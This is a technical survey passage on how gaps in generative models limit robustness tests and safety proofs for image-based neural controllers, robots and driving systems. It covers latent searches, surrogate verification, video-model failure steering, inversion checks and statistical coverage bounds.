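The 94.8% accuracy is the benchmark for a search through a perfect generator. If a search of the same range through a GAN trained on these curves gave 97%, it would overstate robustness by at least 2.2 percentage points. Kindermans and Staats didn't train a GAN, so they didn't measure that gap. With no images missing, worst-case search raised the measured error rate about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%.

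Even here, the search missed errors that it could have reached. Accuracy was lowest, at 94.8%, when the search could move a code by up to 0.075, and it rose when larger moves were allowed. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the limit, because a larger limit includes every curve that a smaller one does. Larger moves often changed the correct answer or produced a curve that was easier to classify, and the search then ended without finding an error. The true worst-case accuracy at the larger limits is therefore at most 94.8% and may be much lower.

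Most of the remaining errors were hard cases, in which the curve barely crossed itself or barely missed. With sharper images, accuracy fell only from 99.59% to 98.62% under the strongest search. If a classifier is this good everywhere in the target set, gaps in the generator can hide few failures. But the training and test curves came from the same formula, and the classifier was trained on tens of millions of perfectly labeled curves. Few developers have data like that, and Kindermans and Staats call learning a high-quality model of real images incredibly difficult.

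### How little a set of samples covers

Testing a small ball around each available image, as pixel attacks do, may not make up for missing images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that such balls can cover very little of the space near the realistic images, even when the available images are close together.

Suppose the realistic images form a surface with k dimensions inside a space with d dimensions, one for each pixel value. The surface has a k-dimensional volume V, which is its area if k is 2. The tester has n images from it and draws a ball of radius ε around each. The true neighbourhood is everything within ε of the surface. If ε is small enough compared with how sharply the surface bends, then

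share of the neighbourhood covered ≤ π^(k/2) × Γ((d − k)/2 + 1)/Γ(d/2 + 1) × ε^k × n/V,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The proof compares the volume of the n balls with the volume of the neighbourhood. The balls fill at most n times the volume of one ball, and less if they overlap. The neighbourhood has a volume at least V times that of a ball of radius ε in the d − k dimensions perpendicular to the surface. Dividing the first volume by the second gives the bound. For a two-dimensional surface, the bound simplifies to (2π/d) × ε² × n/V, so it is inversely proportional to d, the number of pixel values.

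In one of their test problems, each class is a flat square with sides of length 20, and 225 training points form a grid on it. Every point of the square is within a distance of 1 of a training point, so the balls of radius 1 around the training points cover the square completely. But they cover at most 3.5% of the neighbourhood in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.12% in 3,072 dimensions, the number in CIFAR-10. Covering the whole neighbourhood in 100 dimensions would take at least 6,366 points per square.

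The theorem concerns small pixel changes around realistic images, so it doesn't show that a generator leaves out snow. It means that a test of pixel changes around generated images can miss most of the pixel changes around real ones, even if every real image has a generated image close to it. The theorem is about the volume of changes missed, not the errors among them, so it makes overstated robustness plausible but doesn't measure it.

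Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on the two squares to resist changes of up to 1 around each training point, then attacked points midway between the training points. Changes smaller than 1 still caused errors, and the change needed shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 or 6,498 helped but didn't solve the problem. A much simpler classifier, which gives each input the label of the nearest training point, made no errors under the same kind of attack with only the original 450 points. The balls covered just as little of the neighbourhood for that classifier, but the uncovered part contained no failures.

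## Safety proofs and safety tests run on generated images

A search can miss the worst input within its reach, as the search through the SineNet curves did. A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every permitted code at once. Several research groups have therefore tried to prove that camera-guided vehicles are safe, using a generator, which they call a surrogate, in place of the camera.

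Like a search, a proof still covers only the images that the generator can produce, so the tested model's errors in missing regions don't affect either result.

### Joining a generator to a controller

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) develops the method for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

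Proving anything about this system requires specifying which images the camera could record from each position, and no formula describes them. Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers between −1 and 1, and produces an image of the runway as the camera would record it. The latents are mainly meant to capture the aircraft's distance along the runway, which determines whether a centreline dash is in view. The generator's output goes straight into the controller's network, so the two form a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

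The proof then has four steps:

1. Divide all positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can give, for any state in the cell and any permitted latents.
3. Use the equations of motion to list the cells that the aircraft could be in next.
4. Mark every cell that lies off the runway, more than 10 metres from the centreline. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

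An unmarked cell is safe for every image the generator can produce, even if the latents change at every step. A marked cell may still be safe, because step 3 rounds outwards to whole cells. The proof covered every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. A second analysis showed that an aircraft starting within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline settles near it within 16 seconds.

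### A recall measure that searches every latent

Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees are only as strong as the generator's ability to produce the plausible images, so they measured that ability. For each training image o, recorded at state s, they computed

distance(o) = the smallest ‖G(z, s) − o‖ over all permitted latents z,

where the bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall at a distance r is then the share of training images whose distance is at most r.

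This measure suits a proof better than the sample-based scores do. Nearest-neighbour recall and Coverage depend on which images are sampled, whereas this measure uses a verification method to find the closest image anywhere in the latent range. It counts even an image that only a tiny range of latents produces, which is right because the proof covers those latents too.

The measure was useful because the proof needed a small generator. Most verification tools could handle only plain networks of fully connected layers, so Katz and colleagues first trained an ordinary convolutional GAN and then a simpler network to replace it. They trained one version of the simpler network as a GAN, against the large GAN's discriminator, and another mainly to copy the large generator's output for the same inputs.

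The version trained as a GAN collapsed. It seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the centreline dashes, so views with a dash were largely missing. The recall measure detected this. The collapsed generator's distances were larger and more spread out than the copying version's, and its worst match left out large sections of the dash. The copying version's worst match only shifted the angle of the runway's edge line slightly, so the proof used that version.

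The study did not run the proof on the collapsed generator, so it shows the danger without measuring it. If the controller steers badly whenever a dash is in view, a proof that used the collapsed generator would cover almost no views with dashes. It could then guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway when a real one would leave it at the first dash. But the controller may handle dashes well, and then the collapse would have done no harm.

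### Fewer images make a proof easier

If a generator loses some of its images and keeps the rest unchanged, the range of steering angles in step 2 can narrow but not widen. The aircraft then has the same possible next cells or fewer, so step 4 marks the same cells or fewer, and every proved cell stays proved. A team that judges its progress by the number of proved cells therefore has an incentive to use a generator with gaps.

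Katz and colleagues deliberately removed some images by narrowing the range of each latent from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because their first results showed that latents near the edge of the range often produced images with artefacts. This shrank the area of the latent space from 4 to 1.6² = 2.56, a 36% reduction. The cut was reasonable, since a proof shouldn't fail because of images that no camera would record, and Katz and colleagues report that recall did not get significantly worse.

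However, Katz and colleagues measured recall on the same 10,000 images they had used to train the generator. All of those images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so the measurement couldn't show whether the generator misses views from further along the runway or in other weather or lighting. They leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

### From 38% unresolved to none

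Proofs on larger systems often reached no conclusion. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must brake before hitting a stopped vehicle. The surrogate is a GAN that takes the distance to the vehicle and four latent variables and generates a 32 × 32 pixel image of the road ahead. The grid over distance and speed has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second.

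The older kind of proof fails here because of rounding. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds. But the proof rounds outwards to whole cells after every step, so it has to allow for the car being a whole cell (0.6 metres) closer. After enough steps, even a nearly stationary car 60 metres away appears able to crash, so the proof couldn't show that any cell was safe.

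Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several control steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. With three steps joined, they proved 2,669 cells safe. In simulations with the surrogate, they found crashes starting from another 3,463. The remaining 3,868 cells, 38.7% of the total, were unresolved.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used the same GAN to resolve all the unresolved cells, and found 3,867 safe and one unsafe. They combined simulation and forward analysis with a backward analysis, which starts from the crashes and works out which earlier states could have led to them. The backward analysis alone settled 3,774 cells.

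| Surrogate and method | Latents covered | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, three joined steps | Four, each within ±0.01 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Same GAN, combined method | Four, each within ±0.01 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, combined method | Sun altitude, 0° to 90° | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

(The last row belongs to a new surrogate that Akinwande and colleagues trained. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of its unresolved cells.)

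The second row has no unresolved cells, so any remaining doubt about the real car comes mostly from the surrogate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the GAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. They describe the GAN's four latents as drawn from a standard bell curve, but the proof restricts each one to values between −0.01 and 0.01. A single latent falls in this range 0.8% of the time, and all four fall in it together about once in 250 million draws.

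The proof therefore covers a tiny part of the latent space. Unless the generator's output changes extremely fast around zero, it produces almost the same image for every permitted code, so the proof covers little more than one image per distance. The latents are supposed to represent the other car's appearance, the weather and anything else on the road. Even if the GAN can produce a wet road or a white van, the proof probably doesn't cover most such images. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges will need better proof methods, so the limit comes at least partly from the amount of computation required.

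### One image per state

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, removed the latents. Their surrogate, a world model that predicts what the camera will see, produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what range a proof should cover, and that a wide range makes the set of possible futures too large to prove anything.

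That works for their three test problems (a pole balanced on a cart, a car climbing out of a valley and a swinging pendulum). In these simulations the picture depends only on the state, so a model with one image per state can cover every possible image. On a real road, the same position can look different at noon and at dusk, and such a model would by design leave out all but one version. A later version of the paper says that the model may work poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

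Unlike the other proofs, the first version connected the surrogate to the original camera statistically. Geng and colleagues ran the system from many random starting states, once with the original camera images and once with the surrogate's, and recorded the largest gap between the two paths each time. They used conformal prediction to turn those gaps into a bound that holds for a new run at least 95% of the time. They then widened the predicted final states by this bound and checked whether those states still met the goal.

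For the pole on a cart, this step reduced the share of successful cells that they could prove from 85% to 13%. The pole may lean at most 12 degrees (0.21 radians) and the bound was 0.093, so widening used up nearly half the allowed lean on each side. For the car in the valley, the share fell only from 96% to 94%. The later version omits this step and leaves the connection to the real system for future work.

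The bound also holds only for runs drawn in the same way as those used to compute it, and even then up to 5% of runs can exceed it. If snow appeared in 1% of runs, the surrogate could be wrong about every snowy run without breaking the guarantee.

The results for the car in the valley with a GAN as the surrogate can't supply the measurement missing from the aircraft study. They aren't usable evidence that a surrogate overstated safety, because the paper's scores and text contradict each other. The reported recall is 1.0 and the precision is 0.665. If a positive result means a proved success, as it must in the comparison with and without the bound, then the proof passed every cell although a third of them actually fail. But according to the text, the method labelled every cell unsuccessful.

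### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents but gave them a physical meaning. Their colour world model for the braking problem has a single latent, the altitude of the sun, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained it on images from the driving simulator CARLA, each labelled with the sun's altitude, so that the model learned to relate the latent to that altitude.

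This makes the limits of the proof much easier to see than with an ordinary GAN, where nobody can tell what a latent range of ±0.01 leaves out. The proof covers different heights of the sun in one simulated town, but rain, fog and the colour of the other car don't vary. Knowing this doesn't prove that the model draws a low sun correctly, but a tester now knows which photographs to compare.

The model is also tiny, with about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, whose proof didn't fit in the memory of a large graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues also had to simplify the tested controller, replacing the part that estimates distance from the image because the original design is hard to analyse. In about 10 hours of computing on a set of test cells, they proved 120 cells with the simpler design and 10 with one the size of the original, although the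 larger one estimated distance more than twice as accurately. The need for a proof therefore favours a simple generator and a simple controller, and each further kind of variation, such as rain, would probably increase the computing needed.

### What the fidelity scores test

Akinwande and colleagues compared the surrogates' images with simulator images that their world models hadn't trained on. Root mean square error measures the typical difference between pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images.

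| Benchmark | Surrogate | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Small GAN used in the proof | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Aircraft | Largest world model | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models scored better throughout, but these scores don't measure how much of the camera's variation a surrogate covers. Each surrogate generated one image per simulator image, and the GANs and the world models without a physical latent did so with their latents at the centre of the range. A generator that ignored its latents and always generated the central image would score the same as one that used them to generate every kind of road.

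This matters less for the greyscale braking GAN, because its proof covers little besides the central image. The aircraft GAN's proof covers latents from −0.8 to 0.8, and the score gives almost no information about that set of images. The older recall measure did test the set, because it was based on the closest image anywhere in the latent range. Fidelity scores have improved since 2021, but the newer study measures coverage less directly than the older one.

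The colour world model is a partial exception. It received the sun's true altitude for each image, so its score does test whether it draws different altitudes correctly. But the GAN didn't have the altitude, which may explain part of the world model's lead. The GAN may also have been at a disadvantage because its training images, which aren't public, may have looked different from the CARLA images in the comparison.

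Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. That camera is simulated in CARLA, so a claim about a real car would have to account for two gaps, one between the world model and CARLA and one between CARLA and the road.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour in generated video

Robot testers can use generators to simulate tests that are too dangerous to run on real hardware. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots, so that it predicts the video that would follow from the current camera images and a planned sequence of arm positions. The robot's policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the model then generates the result.

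They first checked the simulator against reality, using eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks. Across more than 1,600 real trials in this and the later comparisons, the simulator generally ranked the policies well but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. They then used an image editor to add unfamiliar things to the scenes, such as coloured cloths, soft toys and new objects to pick up, and built the edited scenes with real items. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and extra toys the least.

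For the safety tests, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard, each with an instruction that could lead to a dangerous mistake. A language model filtered out the scenes in which the danger was obvious from the instruction alone. In one scene, the simulated robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

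These are real failures of the policy, and the team found them without first putting a person's hand at risk. But the paper gives examples, not how many scenes the team tried, how many seemed unsafe, or how often the real robot did something dangerous in a scene that the simulator had shown as safe. The comparison of success rates can't make up for these missing counts, because a simulator that is pessimistic on average, as this one was, can still miss a particular kind of accident.

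The Veo-based video model could hide failures in several ways. Choromanski and colleagues say that it has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and they show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Each test lasts eight seconds, which is too short to show an accident that takes a minute to develop. Veo's developers also filtered unsafe content out of its original training data. That is sensible for a public video generator, but it may have made the model less able to depict injuries or accidents, and the study doesn't test whether it did.

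### Steering a video model towards failures

Even if a video model can generate an accident, an ordinary sample may not show one. The same movement of a robot arm can end well or badly, and a tester who generates one video will usually see the more likely outcome. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the bad outcome by adjusting the random noise from which a diffusion model builds the video.

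The tester describes a failure in words, for example "the coffee beans spill". A second model watches the generated video and answers whether this happened, and the search follows the gradient of

log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no").

An unrestrained search could move to noise unlike any the video model was trained on and produce nonsense. Seo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the noise statistically typical. Their driving model starts from 921,600 random numbers, and nearly every random draw of that size has a vector length within a few units of 960. The penalty keeps the noise near that length and discourages patterns that random noise wouldn't contain.

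They first tested the idea on a simulated toy car whose steering sometimes reverses at random, so they could compute which action sequences might lead to a failure. The steered search found most of the possible failures and rarely reported an impossible one. Without the penalty, it produced many false alarms. Ordinary sampling gave few false alarms but often missed failures, even with ten samples.

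The main test used 100 recorded attempts in which a robot had failed at a handling task. The model was given only the first images and the movements from each attempt. Ordinary sampling showed a failure in 54% of cases, and steered sampling in 94%. A tester who relied on ordinary sampling would therefore have passed nearly half of these failed attempts. The model could generate most of the missed failures, but too rarely for ordinary sampling to find them reliably.

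Steering also helped improve a robot's policy. Seo and colleagues retrained the policy on successful demonstrations, but gave little weight to those that went wrong in the steered videos. Its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

Steering didn't help when the model had never learned the failure. Seo and colleagues steered two versions of Vista, a video model for driving, towards a crash. One had extra training on recordings that included collisions, and the other had not trained on collisions. The version without collision training couldn't produce a crash, and its steered videos matched the description less well than unsteered videos from the other version.

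They present this as a strength because it suggests that steering doesn't invent events that are impossible under the model. Steering also made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, which is correct. But collisions do happen on real roads. A tester using the version without collision training would see no crashes, just as a tester would see no spill from the closed bag, and nothing in the two results would show that only the closed-bag result was right.

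This is probably the clearest demonstration so far of an absent region in a safety test, because the search found crashes in one version of the model but failed to find them in the other. Seo and colleagues didn't use the two versions to score the same driving policy, so the result is about the videos and doesn't measure an error in a car's safety rating. They list among their limitations that steering may fail to produce outcomes missing from the training data.

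The prompt restricts the search further, because a tester has to name a failure to search for it. If nobody thinks to ask whether the robot might knock a cup off the table behind it, the search won't target that failure, even if the model could draw it.

### Why a found failure tells us more

The real robot touched the person's hand, which confirmed the failure regardless of the video model's quality. The team had used the model only to choose what to test. If the robot had avoided the hand in every real trial, the team would have lost some time on a false alarm. A generator with large gaps and many flaws can therefore still be a good source of tests, as long as someone checks the results in real trials.

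No single trial can confirm a clean test result, because the tester has no particular scene to recreate. The same is true of safety proofs. An engineer can check a cell marked unsafe in the braking benchmark by driving the car from that distance and speed and seeing whether it crashes. Checking a cell marked safe would require trials in every kind of weather and traffic that the surrogate might have left out.

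A high confirmation rate doesn't show how many failures the generator misses. Suppose a tester finds 20 failures in generated video and reproduces all 20 on the real robot. The simulator's failures are evidently realistic, but the robot might have 20 kinds of failure in total or 200. In the driving-junction study, the generator that caused the most crashes sometimes missed the most kinds of crash.

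A clean result is still worth something, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that before testing, an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a robot has some serious failure. Let c be the chance that the generator can draw that failure, and s the chance that the search finds it if the generator can. After a test that finds nothing, the chance that the failure exists is

0.3 × (1 − cs) / (1 − 0.3cs).

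We can use the 54% and 94% from the robot experiment, where the model had trained on failures at the same tasks, as values of s. A proof that covers every code has an s of 100%.

| Chance that the generator can draw the failure (c) | Chance that the search finds it (s) | Chance that the failure exists after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 24% |
| 50% | 94% | 19% |
| 50% | 100% | 18% |
| 95% | 54% | 17% |
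| 0% | Any | 30% |

If a generator has an even chance of producing the failure, replacing a strong search with a complete proof lowers the remaining risk by only about one percentage point. Ordinary sampling from a generator with better coverage lowers the risk slightly more than that proof does. If the generator can't produce the failure, the risk stays at 30% however long the tester searches.

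## Checking and widening the search set

Real inputs from outside the generator can show how much of the target set it misses. This problem is widespread. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists weak generalisation to underrepresented data as a common limitation.

### Inverting held-out images

Inversion is a search for the latent code that comes closest to reproducing a given image. A tester can use it to check coverage:

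1. Set aside real images that played no part in training the generator.
2. For each image x, start from a random code z and follow the gradient that reduces the distance between G(z) and x. Keep z within the limits that the robustness search uses.
3. Repeat from several random codes and keep the closest match.
4. Count x as missed if the closest match is more than a chosen distance d away.
5. Do the same with images that the generator made from permitted codes.

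If the search finds a close match, the search set contains an image within d of x. If it finds none, either the generator has a gap or the optimiser got stuck. Step 5 measures how often the optimiser gets stuck by testing it on the generator's own images, which the generator can certainly make. If dropping the limits on z produces a match, the generator can make that match, but the limits exclude it from the search set.

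Searches often fail. *Gradient-based deterministic inversion of geophysical data with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) tried to recover two images that its own GAN had made, and only 37% of the runs succeeded. *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on a different GAN. According to the geophysical study, the earlier one used faces, which are more alike, and ran ten times as many steps.

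Restarting the search helps a great deal. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) inverted a face GAN with a single start per image and found a plausible match for 67% of held-out photographs. With ten starts, they found one for 99%. A tester who stopped after one start would have reported that the GAN missed about a third of the held-out faces, when nearly all of those misses were failed searches.

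With ten starts, the search still failed on 4% of the GAN's own images. If every start had an independent 67% chance of success, ten starts would fail on only about one image in 65,000, so some images must be much harder to recover than others. These failures also limit what the check can detect. The search missed 1% of real photographs, but this is not evidence of a gap, because it also missed 4% of the images that the GAN could certainly make.

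Comparing the errors on real and generated images is therefore more informative than looking at the real ones alone. These are the median squared errors that Webster and colleagues found:

| Generator | Held-out photographs | The generator's own images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.228 | 0.0013 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 0.0339 | 0.0178 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.0710 | 0.0703 |

On CIFAR-10, the error was about 175 times larger for real photographs than for the GAN's own images, so the GAN probably can't closely reproduce most of the photographs. On bedrooms, the search did as badly on the GAN's own images as on real ones, so the test doesn't show whether there is a gap.

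Even a low error on generated images doesn't prove that every miss is a gap, because a real target may lack the exact solution that a generated one has, which could make the search harder. Bau and colleagues reduced this problem by inverting only the later layers of the generator. If that easier search also fails to reproduce the pedestrian, a gap is a more likely explanation.

The photographs must be new to the generator, because it may reproduce its training images much better than others. Webster and colleagues trained one generator to reproduce 128 particular faces, and its median error was 33 times larger on held-out faces than on those 128. Inverting training images can still show which parts of its training data a generator dropped. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) inverted 50,000 training photographs of places and measured an average perceptual distance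 of 0.433 for its own method and 0.528 for an ordinary GAN. But inverting training images can't reveal that a generator is missing snow if the training photographs contain none.

### Choosing the distance

The result of the check can depend almost entirely on d. Webster and colleagues counted a squared error below 0.1 as a plausible match and one below 0.025 as an exact copy. Progressive GAN could reproduce 96% of held-out faces by the looser standard but fewer than half by the stricter one, since its median error was 0.0339.

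*GANs for Biological Image Synthesis* (2017) inverted held-out microscope images of cells and compared each reconstruction error with the distance from that image to the nearest training image. If a generator can't produce an image closer to the new one than an existing photograph is, searching the generator adds little near that image.

Pixel distance can also miss the difference that matters. A distant pedestrian may occupy 20 pixels, so an image of the same road without the pedestrian is very close by this measure. A tester can add the requirement that the tested model respond to the match as it does to the real image. Akinwande and colleagues made a related comparison by plotting the obstacle distance that the car's network estimated from simulator images and from each surrogate's images.

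This second requirement also has a weakness. If the tested model ignores pedestrians, it will respond the same way to the street with or without one. A person or a separate detector should therefore check a sample of the matches.

### What a clean check proves

The 3/N rule for random draws from a generator also works for real inputs. If a tester checks n independent real inputs and finds no misses, then with 95% confidence the generator misses less than about 3/n of real inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that limit is 0.03%, and the check takes about a week at one minute per inversion.

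The bound also works when there are a few misses. It is about 4.7/n with one miss and about 10.5/n with five. Failed searches can only add misses, so they can raise the bound but never make it too low.

The bound covers how much is missing, but not how badly the tested model does on the missing part. If a fleet of cars meets a million scenes a day and 0.03% of them are missing, the driving system could fail on all 300 missing scenes.

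The tester can learn something about the worst case by running the tested model on every photograph that the generator missed. This takes very little compute and needs no generator. If the model fails on one of these photographs, the tester has found a real failure that the search could not have found.

The bound also requires the n inputs to be independent draws from the conditions of use. Ten thousand photographs taken in July provide no evidence about January. Ten thousand frames from 20 drives are also much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent frames, because the weather rarely changes during a drive. For a gap that depends on the weather, n is closer to 20, which raises the limit to about 14%.

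### Reproducing known failures

A tester mostly wants to know how many failures the generator can't produce. A recapture test measures this more directly than inverting ordinary photographs, which measures how much of the data the generator misses. The tester collects failures from a source that doesn't depend on the generator, such as accident reports, test drives or random simulations, and counts how many the generator can reproduce.

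Suppose the tester collects 40 failures of a driving system. Inversion finds a close match for 30 of them, and the system also fails on 24 of those matches, so the generator can reproduce 60% of the known failures. Without hints, the ordinary search finds 12 of the 24, which is 30% of the original 40. If the engineer initially put the chance of a serious failure at 30%, a clean test lowers it only to 23%.

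Two studies described earlier amount to recapture tests. In the west scenario at the simulated junction, the diffusion model came close to only 43% of the known crashes. The steered video model did much better. It recaptured 94 of 100 recorded robot failures, which suggests a true share between about 87% and 98%. But the testers gave it the first images and the robot's movements from each failure, so it didn't have to find the situation by itself.

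A related calculation, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a rough total for the kinds of failure, including those nobody has found. Suppose a search with the generator found 20 kinds of failure, and independent test drives found ten, including five that the search had also found. The search found half of the kinds seen in the test drives, so it has probably found about half of all kinds, which puts the total near 40.

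The estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same easy failures. A second generator trained on the same photographs is therefore a poor source, as is a list of accidents that engineers have already used to improve the first generator. Recapture tests also cannot account for failures that neither source can reveal.

### Sampling rare images and pooling generators

If the checks find that a region is rare, changing how the generator samples may be enough. Singh and colleagues measured the effect on a diffusion model of small ImageNet pictures:

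| Sampling method | Recall | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier guidance | 0.529 | 5.48 |
| No guidance | 0.629 | 2.08 |
| Reversed guidance, first setting | 0.652 | 3.04 |
| Reversed guidance, second setting | 0.670 | 4.23 |
| Earlier method with extra networks | 0.681 | 5.70 |

Turning guidance off produced the largest gain and improved both scores. Reversing it added another two to four points of recall, but the second setting doubled the FID. FID doesn't measure how many images are unrealistic, so a tester would still have to check the failures by hand. Malformed images may also account for part of the gain in recall.

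If one generator misses a region, another may cover it. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) combined five generators trained on the same collection of faces. A mixture that took 25%, 40%, 1%, 8% and 26% of its images from them had a better FID than any of the five alone.

Those weights suit an average score but not a worst-case search. The generator that supplies 1% of the images might be the only one that draws a certain kind of face. A robustness tester should search each generator separately and report the highest loss that people confirm. The missing region then shrinks to what every generator misses.

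How much pooling shrinks the gap depends on how much the generators' gaps overlap. Two generators that each miss 20% of the data together miss only 4% if their gaps are independent, but still 20% if their gaps are identical. Generators trained on the same photographs all miss what is absent from those photographs, so pooling generators with different training data is probably more useful than pooling generators with different designs. Pooling also combines the generators' unrealistic images, and searching five generators takes roughly five times as much work as searching one.

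### Adding pixel changes around generated images

A tester can also widen the search set by allowing small pixel changes to each generated image. The search then covers every G(z) + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If every real image lies within ε of a generated one, this wider set contains all the real images.

However, ε would have to be more than twice the usual attack size just to cover the typical error of Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator, and far larger to cover a missing class. An ε that large lets in a huge number of noisy images that no camera would record.

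The search would then mostly find pixel noise. Even a classifier trained to resist latent attacks can have almost no resistance to pixel changes, so a search that allowed both could find a failure whatever image the generator produced. Small pixel changes can make up for slight errors in colour or sharpness, but they can't turn a bare street into a snowy one. The tester should report results with and without pixel changes, so that readers can tell which kind of change caused a failure.

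### Adapting the generator to each test

A tester can change the generator during the search instead of searching a fixed one. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HyNeA, which makes one image from random noise and then trains a small addition to the diffusion model until the tested model gives a chosen wrong answer.

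The addition starts as a copy of some of the diffusion model's layers, connected so that at first it has no effect. It takes the tested model's current prediction as input. The loss measures both the pixel difference from the first image and how far the tested model's prediction is from the chosen wrong answer. HyNeA computes the gradient through all the denoising steps and updates only the addition.

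Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two searches through fixed generators on ten ImageNet classes. Mimicry mixes the codes of a GAN, and GIFTbench is the diffusion-based search from Maryam and colleagues. The ranges cover three tested classifiers:

| Method | Images that changed the prediction | Variety score | People still saw the original class | Realism, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 0.179–0.190 | 78.7% | 0.750 |
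| GIFTbench | 100% | 0.099–0.130 | 46.3% | 0.438 |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 0.147–0.151 | 28.7% | 0.388 |

HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 runs of the tested model per image, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, though each run took far more computing. Its images were clearly better, but raters didn't confirm the original class in about a fifth of them, so some apparent failures may be correct answers. There were only 20 raters, and they agreed only moderately. GIFTbench could handle just two of the ten classes.

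The results on faces are harder to interpret. HyNeA changed the tested classifier's prediction every time, but the test relied only on that same classifier to determine whether a face had glasses or a smile. If HyNeA added a convincing pair of glasses and the classifier detected them, the test counted that as a failure.

Changing the weights can in principle produce images that no code produced before, so HyNeA might reach an absent region. The study doesn't measure recall or Coverage, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Its variety score measures how spread out the images' features are in a recognition network, and that spread can increase without filling any missing region. The loss also favours the smallest pixel change that causes an error, which discourages adding snow because snow changes nearly every pixel. HyNeA is still a good way to find realistic failures near an image the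 generator can already produce.

### A safety proof that allows for the gap

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, include the gap in their proof. They assume that for every vehicle position and environmental condition, some permitted latent gives an image within ε of what the camera would record. This assumption resembles the necessary subset property but is stricter, because it has to hold for all images instead of one pair.

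The proof then covers every image within ε of a generated one. For a given starting position, a verification tool computes everywhere the vehicle could go in K steps if the camera recorded any image in that widened set. If the assumption holds and none of those places is unsafe, the starting position is safe for K steps whatever the surroundings look like.

Checking every possible start would take too much computing, so Ma and colleagues draw N starts at random. If the proof succeeds for V of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

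share of all starts that are safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. They used 2,000 starts, which makes the last term about three percentage points at 95% confidence. If the proof succeeded for 1,900 of them, at least 92% of all starts would be safe. The formula is cautious when there are no failures. If all 2,000 succeeded, it would guarantee 97%, while the 3/n rule would give 99.85%.

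The guarantee is only semi-probabilistic because it averages over starting positions but takes the worst case over the surroundings. It assumes that the starting positions are drawn independently from those in real use and that the equations of motion are correct.

The weakest part is ε, for which Ma and colleagues report no measured value. They say that in practice the assumption amounts to having enough training data and a rich enough generator. But their generator produces grey images of only 8 × 16 pixels from ten latents, and they used only 400 photographs to adapt it for a model car in a miniature city. The random starts don't test the assumption, because the proof uses only generated images. The version published in 2026 adds tests on a simulated drone.

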